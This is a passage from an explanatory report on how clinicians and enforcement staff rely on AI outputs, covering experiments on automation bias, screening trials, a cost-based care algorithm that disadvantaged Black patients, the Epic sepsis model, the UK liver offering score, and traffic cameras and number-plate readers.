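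Some of the seven harmful changes may have come from following a correct diagnosis, so not all seven are necessarily cases of following a wrong one. Doctors recommend a biopsy based on how risky a lump looks and how big it is, so many harmless lumps qualify. The experts who set the standard recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, although only one had cancer. An operator who dropped a recommended biopsy because the program correctly labelled the lump "possibly benign" would therefore count as having made an error. One patient had a large benign lump of this kind. The program labelled it correctly 90% of the time, yet that patient accounted for four of the 11 changes.

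The operators also affected the advice they received, because they held the probe and chose the image. The program's accuracy on the same five patients ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' experience made no significant difference to its accuracy. A machine's advice isn't a fully independent second opinion when operators supply its input.

The trial had only five patients and 11 changes, too few to give a reliable rate. It does show that a program can change which patients get the wrong recommendation without affecting average accuracy.

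### Doctors who ignore good advice

The one-in-seven figure comes from a study of dermatologists, who had the opposite problem to the inexperienced radiologists. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI rating on the same scale and could revise their own. The researchers truthfully told them that the AI was 80% accurate, but not which five of the 24 cases it got wrong.

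Because the dermatologists answered both before and after the advice, it's possible to see what the advice changed:

| Dermatologist's answer | Advice was wrong | Advice was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 487 | 2,847 |
| Right before, wrong after | 82 | 6 |
| Wrong before, right after | 3 | 139 |
| Wrong before and after | 543 | 1,245 |
| Total | 1,115 | 4,237 |

When dermatologists received wrong advice, their final answer was wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%). In 543 of those 625 cases, they had already been wrong before seeing the advice. They had initially been right in 569 cases, and changed to a wrong answer in 82 of them (14%). A study that recorded only final answers might have reported 56% as the rate of automation bias.

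The dermatologists were just as reluctant to accept correct advice. Of the 1,384 wrong answers for which the AI gave correct advice, they corrected only 139 (10%). Their overall accuracy therefore rose by just one percentage point, from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas always copying the AI would have given 79%. In this experiment, they left 1,245 errors uncorrected despite correct advice, far more than the 82 errors that wrong advice caused.

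Part of the explanation is that the dermatologists moved only slightly towards the AI's rating. They gave it an average weight of about 0.1, compared with 0.3 in earlier research on advice. At that weight, someone who rated a malignant lesion 30 and saw an AI rating of 80 would move to 35, which still counts as benign. The scoring was also strict, since any answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained no more from the AI than the others did.

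This study can easily be confused in secondary accounts with another on a similar subject that had 223 participants. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, showed physicians and nurses images of wounds with AI recommendations. They found a much stronger influence. Liu and colleagues report that correct advice made a right decision ten times as probable and that wrong advice lowered accuracy well below its starting level. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot grow tenfold. Someone with an even chance of being right would then be right 91% of the time.

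Doctors may also fail to benefit from a good language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. Those with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The gap may reflect under-reliance, but the doctors had to decide what to ask the model, so some may never have seen the answers it gave when tested alone.

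Software that makes suggestions without waiting for a question might avoid that problem. The voice-based tool in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) did so while the doctor was still gathering information. The researchers conclude that such a tool's value may depend on how its output fits into the doctor's reasoning as well as on the model's capability. They also saw a sign of over-reliance.

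### Screening trials

The best evidence that AI support can improve clinical decisions comes from screening, where researchers have tested it on large numbers of real patients. Sánchez summarises the results of MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to reading with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

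A higher detection rate would not rule out harmful reliance on the AI, because radiologists might find more cancers where it flags something and miss more where it does not. Many of those missed cancers would be diagnosed before the next screening round, as interval cancers. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76. The uncertainty around that comparison runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial makes a large rise in missed cancers unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms among healthy women.

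MASAI wasn't designed to measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong output. They may have accepted many and still benefited overall from the system, as the operator did in the worked example of a thousand cases. The trial also didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

Software that marks possible growths on the video during colonoscopy has a similar benefit. Sánchez cites a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, in which the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the gain in the first trial was in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people went on to develop cancer. These results apply to doctors while they are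 using the software and don't show whether their unaided skill declines.

### Why the reported rates differ

The experiments' results differ somewhat less when compared on the same measure. The table gives the share of correct decisions after correct advice and after wrong advice.

| Operators | Share of advice that was wrong | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
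| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | 52% | 83.5% | 50.0% |
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 21% | 70.5% | 43.9% |

On this measure the dermatologists look much like the very experienced radiologists, although only the dermatologists' resistance to the advice is known. Advice accounts for only about 10 of the 27 points between their last two columns. The rest of the gap existed before any advice appeared, when they were right in 67.3% of the cases where the AI was about to be right and 51.0% of those where it was about to be wrong. The researchers had picked the cases for wrong advice at random, and these happened to be harder. The other participants gave no first answer, so the same correction can't be made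 for them.

Wrong advice may also be harder to recognise in difficult cases. In the nurse study, participants' trust in right and wrong recommendations differed less when they found a case hard, though Choudhury and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research.

Expertise in the specific task seems to protect people from wrong advice more than a medical qualification does. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes 50 general practitioners who judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct output raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the output was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed. Those who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting wrong output. The specialists in Küper's experiment were still right in 44% of cases where the output was wrong, though the images and scoring were different.

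The effect of the error rate is less clear. The nurses and physicians received the most wrong advice and did best after it, which is consistent with frequent errors making people wary. But they had only two options, so guessing alone would have made them right half the time. What people know about the errors may matter as much as their number. Küper's dermatologists knew the AI's accuracy from the start, and Choudhury's participants found out after each case. In another wound-image experiment, Kücking et al. (*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*) told participants to expect recommendations but did not warn them that some could be wrong.

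Clinicians who give their own answer before seeing the machine's don't always hold on to it. The dermatologists and most of the ultrasound operators did, but in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), ear specialists and trainees switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time when it disagreed with their first diagnosis. Professors switched less often (66%) than senior residents (84%).

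Their readiness to switch mostly helped them. Over 1,300 assessments they corrected 384 errors and turned 46 right answers into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases the AI's diagnosis matched their first, correct one, so the change can't have come from following it. Some people evidently change their minds on a second look regardless of the advice, which supports the doubt raised earlier about the pathology experiment. In the other 13 cases the AI's advice was wrong. The published counts imply that when clinicians started with the right answer and got wrong advice, they gave up their answer at least 28% of the time, twice the dermatologists' rate. They still gained far more from the AI than the dermatologists did, because they also accepted its good advice. A low rate of following wrong advice can simply mean that people are ignoring the advice altogether.

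Whether clinicians can accept correct advice and reject wrong advice depends on how easily they can check it. This is fairly easy in colonoscopy, because the doctor can immediately look at the spot the software has marked. A diagnosis given without reasons is harder to check. In an experiment described by LMU Klinikum (2026), a Munich university hospital, radiologists worked without AI or received a language model's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. They were most accurate with the explanation, which gave image features and reasons for excluding other conditions that they could compare with what they knew. A less expert reader may be unable to test any of these claims, and a well-argued explanation could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing to them.

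## How have biased models affected patient care?

The best-documented effect of biased models on patients is on who gets offered care. One US model ranked Black patients below White patients who were less ill, and patient charities argue that the UK's score for allocating donated livers disadvantages younger adults. A widely used US sepsis alert had a different fault, working worst for patients whose doctors did not yet suspect sepsis. Clinicians could in principle have corrected some of these errors, but others never reached a clinician because the score alone determined which patients the hospital considered.

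### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one commercial model at a large academic hospital, using the 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

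The model took one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital ranked patients by this prediction and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred only those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

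Cost was a proxy label for illness, a reasonable choice on its face because sick people usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. But costs measure the care that patients receive, and Black patients received less care for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other possible causes, such as poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

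Patients with the same medical costs can differ in how sick they are. As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same conditions. A Black patient with five conditions then costs as much as a White patient with four, so a model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score.

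The hospital's data showed the same pattern. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Yet the two groups had similar costs in the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

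In symbols, let R be the score, C the next year's cost and H the number of chronic conditions. The model roughly satisfied

average C given R, for Black patients = average C given R, for White patients,

but at the same time

average H given R, for Black patients > average H given R, for White patients.

The first line is a standard fairness test called calibration. An auditor who applied it to cost would have passed the model. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had the model's inputs and predictions alongside the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results, which outside researchers rarely get.

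The researchers also ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers did not estimate how many people became sicker because they missed a place.

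### How much the doctors corrected

The referrals let doctors correct the ranking, since they knew their patients and could decide whom to enrol. To see how much difference this made, the researchers compared actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How patients were chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
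| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

Human decisions raised the Black share of selected patients by 0.9 percentage points compared with choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised it by 8.6 points. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their statistical test did not rule out chance as the explanation for the 0.9-point increase.

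These figures don't show that the doctors trusted the score too much, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended. The laboratory experiments could compare a clinician's answers before and after the advice, but here nobody recorded whom the doctors would have chosen without the score. Counting enrolled patients by race would not have alerted the doctors to the bias. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of those enrolled, so the programme might have seemed to favour them.

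Doctors received no referrals for patients below the 55th percentile, so they had no opportunity to correct the score's errors. Some of these patients were presumably Black people whose low costs concealed serious illness, and the score largely determined whether they were enrolled. High scores did not always lead to enrolment. The score automatically identified the top 3% of patients, but only 1.3% of the yearly records in the study showed enrolment.

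### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model learned to predict. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
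|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, while that group's share of all costs fell by 4.4 percentage points. All three models could seem like reasonable ways to find patients in need. But a count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less often may be sicker than their records show.

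The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The change was still experimental when the paper appeared in October 2019. The researchers and the manufacturer were developing a version they hoped to release later, and the researchers were not paid for this work.

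In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat the case as one example of a wider problem with proxy labels, which they call target variable bias. They found that only a small fraction of experiments on how people make decisions with AI examine this problem. Most experiments score people and models against a recorded answer that they assume is correct. In such an experiment, a doctor who rejects a low cost-based score because a patient is plainly ill would be marked wrong if the patient turned out to be cheap to treat.

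### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and it requires fast treatment. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. It developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A hospital can set a score above which the software alerts a nurse or doctor. The clinician then decides whether to examine or treat the patient, so any harm from a wrong score also depends on the clinician's judgement.

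Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. Even if they responded to only one alert per stay, clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

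Stays that the model did not flag were only slightly less likely to involve sepsis than stays overall (about 5.4%, compared with 6.6%). The lack of a flag was far more reassuring in the breast screening example.

The model also found few patients whom clinicians had overlooked. Of the 843 patients with sepsis that it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it can't improve how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without. Wong and colleagues measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Random scores would give 50%. Wong and colleagues found 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

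*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Michigan, examined whether the scores rose before clinicians suspected sepsis. The same measure was 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the study also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.

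The likely reason is that the patient's record reflects what doctors think. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures or antibiotics, and a model can learn that patients with such orders often have sepsis. Its score then rises after the doctor's suspicion and appears to confirm it. As a result, the model is systematically weakest for the patients who most need someone to notice them. Neither study measured whether the alerts changed anyone's treatment or survival, and both came from one university's hospitals.

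The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed the input data and the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures describe the original version. Locally trained models may differ between hospitals, so one hospital's results are now a weaker guide to how the model performs at others.

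False alarms can also harm patients, because clinicians may learn to ignore true ones. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that high false-alarm rates reduce both trust and responsiveness. It also reports that a model may produce more false alarms and miss more cases among patients unlike those in its training data, which can delay treatment for some groups. Results seem better when hospitals plan the response along with the alert. With a different system, Sepsis Watch, a rapid-response nurse reviews the output and can escalate the case. Hospitals using this approach gave antibiotics sooner, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence that more patients survive.

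### Allegations about surgical navigation

A surgeon who relies on software to locate an instrument inside a patient's head may have much less to check it against than a doctor who can examine a patient after a doubtful sepsis alert. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, February 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this situation with the TruDi Navigation System, a sinus surgery device to which its maker added machine learning in 2021.

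In the roughly three years that the system was on the market before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most cases the system had allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery are suing in Texas, and both allege that the AI contributed. The same surgeon operated on both. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

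None of this establishes that the AI caused an injury. The FDA warns that such reports may be incomplete, that several may describe the same incident, and that they aren't enough on their own to determine fault. The counts also don't show how many operations used the device before and after the change. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent, which announced the AI feature, denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the device. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

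Even if the allegations are true, "automation bias" may be the wrong term. Under the stricter definition given earlier, it would apply only if the surgeons had evidence that contradicted what the screen showed.

### How the UK liver score ranks patients

For many of the livers available in the UK, a score decides which patient is offered the organ first. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. The scheme matches livers from brain-dead donors to patients across the country. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant says it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

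For most adults who are not emergency cases, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. Statistical models of survival use details of the patient and the donor to estimate how long the patient would live with and without the liver, counting only the next five years:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected years lived with the transplant − expected years lived without it.

A hospital receives the offer for a named patient. Its clinicians can decline the liver if they judge it unsuitable for that patient, but they can't give it to someone else on their list whom they consider more deserving. The score determines who is offered it next. Clinicians often decline offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports a median of two named offers per donor, and one patient received 34 offers.

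The five-year limit matters most for younger patients. These invented figures show how it can reverse a ranking:

| | Years in next five without transplant | Years in next five with transplant | Score | Gain over whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 28 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 25 years |
| Patient aged 62 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 12 years |

The younger patient would gain about twice as many years in total but has less than half the score. Most people who receive a transplant survive for much of the five years, so the figures in the second column can't differ much. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the model's prediction of how soon each patient would die without a transplant, and younger people can often survive longer without one than older people with the same disease.

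Survival over five years is thus a proxy for the full benefit of a transplant, much as cost was a proxy for illness. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities explain that the scheme's designers used five years because they lacked longer-term data. The charities argue that more data now exist and that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.

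### The dispute over younger patients

The scheme's developers reply that it has worked as intended. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not decline. More livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, but death rates on the list became similar across age groups. On this view, the score corrected an imbalance in which older patients had been more likely to die waiting for a liver.

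Later figures support the defence only in part. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults on the non-emergency list died or became too ill to stay on it within a year of joining. Under the scheme, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12% depending on the year. The share within two years of joining was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% under it. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. These comparisons over time include the pandemic, when hospitals suspended some patients from the list and the scheme stopped making named offers for more than three months.

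Fewer deaths on the list would not resolve the charities' complaint, because a 30-year-old who waits for years and survives doesn't appear in the death rate, however ill they are during that time. Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis have described the wait as "years lost". How to weigh this against an older patient's higher risk of dying soon is a question of values that no improvement in the model could settle. But the charities' objection to the five-year limit seems strong by the scheme's own standard, because a score that excludes every year after the fifth can't show which patient would gain the most life-years.

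Errors in the model and changes to it also took effect without any clinician choosing them. In September 2019, during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, an untested software change altered the number of patients who appeared as candidates for named offers. Staff removed it eight days later. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the score's parameters in October 2022. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee had discussed the parameter for whether a patient was in hospital, it set that parameter to zero.

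Clinicians have more discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because these are offered to a hospital, which chooses the patient. Such livers accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support calls this route a "lifeline" for some of its members, since doctors can use it to help people whom the score disadvantages. It wants to keep the route until a revised scheme has proved fair. However, a hospital's choices may be less consistent and harder to inspect than a national score.

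NHS Blood and Transplant put the scheme under formal review, and in March 2025 British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* invited patients to contribute. According to PSC Support's September 2025 response, *NLOS*, the draft report linked the disadvantage of patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis to the weight the score gives to age. It recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, and a tool for calculating patients' priority. The proposed appeals process would let patients challenge their ranking, which matters more here than in the US programme because their own doctors can't move them up the national list.

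The review has not yet led to a new score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), effective from 3 October 2025, kept the National Liver Offering Scheme. In *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), Derek Manas, the organisation's medical director for transplantation, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. PSC Support says that changes to the scheme that officials had already agreed had still not been made after more than five years.

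## What happens when traffic enforcement relies on machine alerts?

People reject most machine alerts in traffic enforcement before anyone has to pay a fine or pull over. In two Australian states, only about 4% of the cases that phone and seatbelt cameras flagged ended in a fine. In Roseville, California, 71% of alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies came from misread number plates, and the police say none of the misreads led to a stop. But in other US towns, officers have held innocent people at gunpoint after a camera misread one character on a number plate.

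### From photograph to fine

In Queensland, roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and a machine-learned model checks the photos for two offences, using a phone and not wearing a seatbelt properly. The model filters out photos that probably don't show an offence. An employee of the outside vendor that runs the system looks at each remaining photo, which software has cropped to protect people's privacy. If the employee thinks a photo shows an offence, it goes to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review it and decide whether to issue a fine. Drivers can contest the fine in court.

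According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the model made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and sent about 2.7 million to the vendor's reviewers, who passed 137,000 to the Revenue Office. The office issued 114,000 fines, including some that it later withdrew.

Victoria has a similar programme. The contractor Jenoptik Australia runs the cameras and does the first reviews, and the police decide on the fines. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) reports that of every 1,000 vehicles photographed, the software flagged 147, the contractor's reviewers sent seven to the police, and the police issued fines for six.

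| | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software checked | 208.4 million assessments | 31.4 million vehicles |
| Share it flagged for human review | 1.3% | 14.7% |
| Share of flagged cases that the contractor's reviewers passed on | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Share of flagged cases that ended in a fine | 4.2% | 4.1% |

The shares flagged in Queensland and Victoria aren't comparable, because Queensland's model can assess the same vehicle separately for each offence. The software may also differ. The Victorian auditors describe the software used in their state as image recognition that applies built-in rules, so it's unclear how much of it is machine-learned.

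If the fines were correct, the software's positive predictive value was at least 4%, and possibly higher, because reviewers also reject photos that are too unclear to serve as evidence. A low value is not necessarily a fault, because few road users break these laws. The Victorian government put the share at 0.69% in mid-2023 and 0.47% two years later. The Queensland auditors also see an advantage in the large number of reviews, because people can check more of the model's work while its accuracy improves.

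### What the reviewers add

The vendor's reviewers in Queensland rejected about 95% of the photos the model sent them, so they weren't approving its output by default. Staff at the Revenue Office, who make the final decision, are probably more tempted to do so. A vendor reviewer can expect nearly every photo to be a false alarm, whereas about 83% of the photos that reach the Revenue Office end in a fine. Staff there have less reason to doubt any one photo, although they turned down about 23,000 cases in 2024.

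Neither audit estimates how many fines were wrong, but even a 1% error rate would have meant 1,140 mistaken fines in Queensland in 2024.

Victoria has more stages of review. One Jenoptik employee checks each flagged photo, and a team leader checks that the camera was operating validly, for example that it was in the right place. Two employees then judge the photo independently, and a team leader settles any disagreement. Reviewers can reject a photo if they can't tell whether the driver is holding a phone or something else, such as a wallet, and they can refer doubtful cases to the police. If a driver contests a fine in court, the police bear the cost and risk of the case, which gives them a reason to be careful.

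The Victorian auditors concluded that this process works as intended and reduces the risk of incorrect fines. However, the two employees' agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. They judge the photo independently, but both know that the software flagged it, which could push them towards the same mistake.

Both audits found weaknesses in oversight. Queensland's transport department compares the model's results with human assessments every week and meets the vendor every quarter. But it had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment, which state policy had required since September 2024. The auditors therefore concluded that the department didn't know whether it had identified all the programme's ethical risks. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), an audit official told a parliamentary committee that the results of the weekly checks also help to train the model. Replacing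 the reviewers would therefore remove a source of training data as well as a safeguard.

In Victoria, the justice department accepted some of Jenoptik's figures on its own performance without verifying them. The department approved a software change in March 2024 but kept no record of what happened after a trial on two cameras. Until the department approved a new version in December 2025, it couldn't be certain which software was running. Anyone trying to explain a rise or fall in false alarms during that time would not know whether the software had changed.

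### When the reviewer agrees with a false detection

In autumn 2023, a camera on the A2 motorway in the Netherlands photographed Tim Hanssen scratching his head. He received a €380 fine for using a phone, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*. One report says that a person examined the photo and confirmed the fine. Hanssen contested it and faced a wait of up to 26 weeks for a decision.

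Another report suggests that the training data may have contained few photos of people with an empty hand against their ear. If so, the model could learn to flag any hand near the ear, even an empty one. That would be model bias, because the false alarms would fall mostly on drivers who touch their heads.

Automation bias may have caused the reviewer's mistake, since the photo should have shown that the hand was empty. But a blurred hand can look like it is holding a phone, and the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the alert.

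PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) describes a similar case. A woman named Floortje was fined €439 after she held an ice pack to her face following the removal of a wisdom tooth. She asked for the photo and saw that the ice pack was much bigger than a phone and that her phone was in its holder. She planned to challenge the fine. A driver who paid without asking for the photo would not have discovered the evidence in their favour.

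Some errors can't be identified from the photo alone. At the Queensland hearing, the committee's chair, James Lister, said that several constituents had a medical reason for not wearing a seatbelt and kept a doctor's letter in the car. They used to show the letter to any officer who stopped them, but it doesn't appear in a camera's photo. The model correctly detects that such a driver has no seatbelt on, and a careful reviewer will agree. The resulting mistakes affect these drivers in particular, and closer review of the photo would not prevent them. Lister said that the state now expected these drivers to complete a new form.

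### How a plate reader produces an alert

An automatic number-plate reader photographs a passing car and converts its plate number into text. Software then checks the text against a "hot list" of vehicles that are stolen, linked to crimes or connected with missing people, and alerts the police if it finds a match.

In Los Angeles, the alert appears on the patrol car's computer. It doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the list, so officers have to look that up. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) explains that department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before making a stop. Officers often treat these stops as high-risk, calling for backup, a helicopter and a supervisor, and ordering the driver out of the car.

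An alert can be wrong because the software misread the plate. Dirt or a plate frame can cause errors, and the software may mistake a 0 for an O or a 2 for a 7. It may also detect a plate where there isn't one. PetaPixel reports that a British driver with the plate KN19TER was fined in 2021 after a woman walked through a bus lane in a T-shirt that read "KNITTER".

An alert can also be wrong even when the software reads the plate correctly. A stolen car may be back with its owner while its plate is still on the list, or an officer may have entered the wrong plate. Comparing the car's plate with the list exposes a misread but won't catch these errors, because the plate does match.

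Some false matches result from the system's design. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation of an alert for the characters 34 DTM. The camera found those characters on a plate that also had others, and the software reported a match. Police want such alerts because they sometimes have only a partial plate at first. The system then depends on an officer noticing the extra characters.

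### Why an accurate reader can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a city's cameras read one million plates, of which 100 belong to wanted cars. The system flags 95 of those 100 and falsely matches 0.02% of the other 999,900, or about 200 cars. Although the false-match rate is low, about 200 of the 295 alerts the police receive, or 68%, are wrong.

Halving the false-match rate would still leave about half the alerts wrong. For 95% of alerts to be correct, the system could falsely match only about five cars per million.

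Outdated listings add to the problem. Suppose another 20 of the cars have been recovered but are still listed, and the system flags 19 of them. A dispatcher then compares every photo with the listed plate and catches every misread.

| | All alerts | Alerts left after the plate check |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted cars | 95 | 95 |
| Misread plates | 200 | 0 |
| Recovered cars still on the list | 19 | 19 |
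| Share of alerts that are wrong | 70% | 17% |

The plate check removes most of the wrong alerts, but one in six of the remaining alerts still points to an innocent driver. Officers who have just confirmed the plate may well be too confident in the alert.

### What Roseville counted

The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 camera alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars or cars linked to felonies, according to Carscoops (2026), which summarises records that Business Insider obtained. It found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and the other 416 were correct matches. The cameras had confused similar characters and taken blurred pictures. Internal emails show that engineers at the manufacturer, Flock Safety, worked on recurring accuracy problems.

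The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. Most misreads cause no alert, because the wrong characters don't match anything on the list. Flock has claimed that its cameras read 93% of plates correctly, which implies a 7% error rate. At that rate, the example above would require only one misread in 350 to match a listed plate by chance, so Roseville's count and Flock's claim could both be true.

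Flock's claims are hard to compare because they measure different things. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* reports that the company says its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly in optimal conditions. If character errors were independent, a camera with 96% accuracy per character would read only about 75% of seven-character plates correctly (0.96⁷).

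TechSpot reports that Flock attributed Roseville's errors to an unusual camera setup, and that the company supplies about 6,000 other communities. Flock's explanation may well be right, in which case Roseville would be a poor guide to other places. But it would also mean that the system has model bias, because its errors are concentrated where conditions are unusual.

Roseville's cameras also failed to alert police to some wanted vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. A count of wrong alerts doesn't include these missed vehicles.

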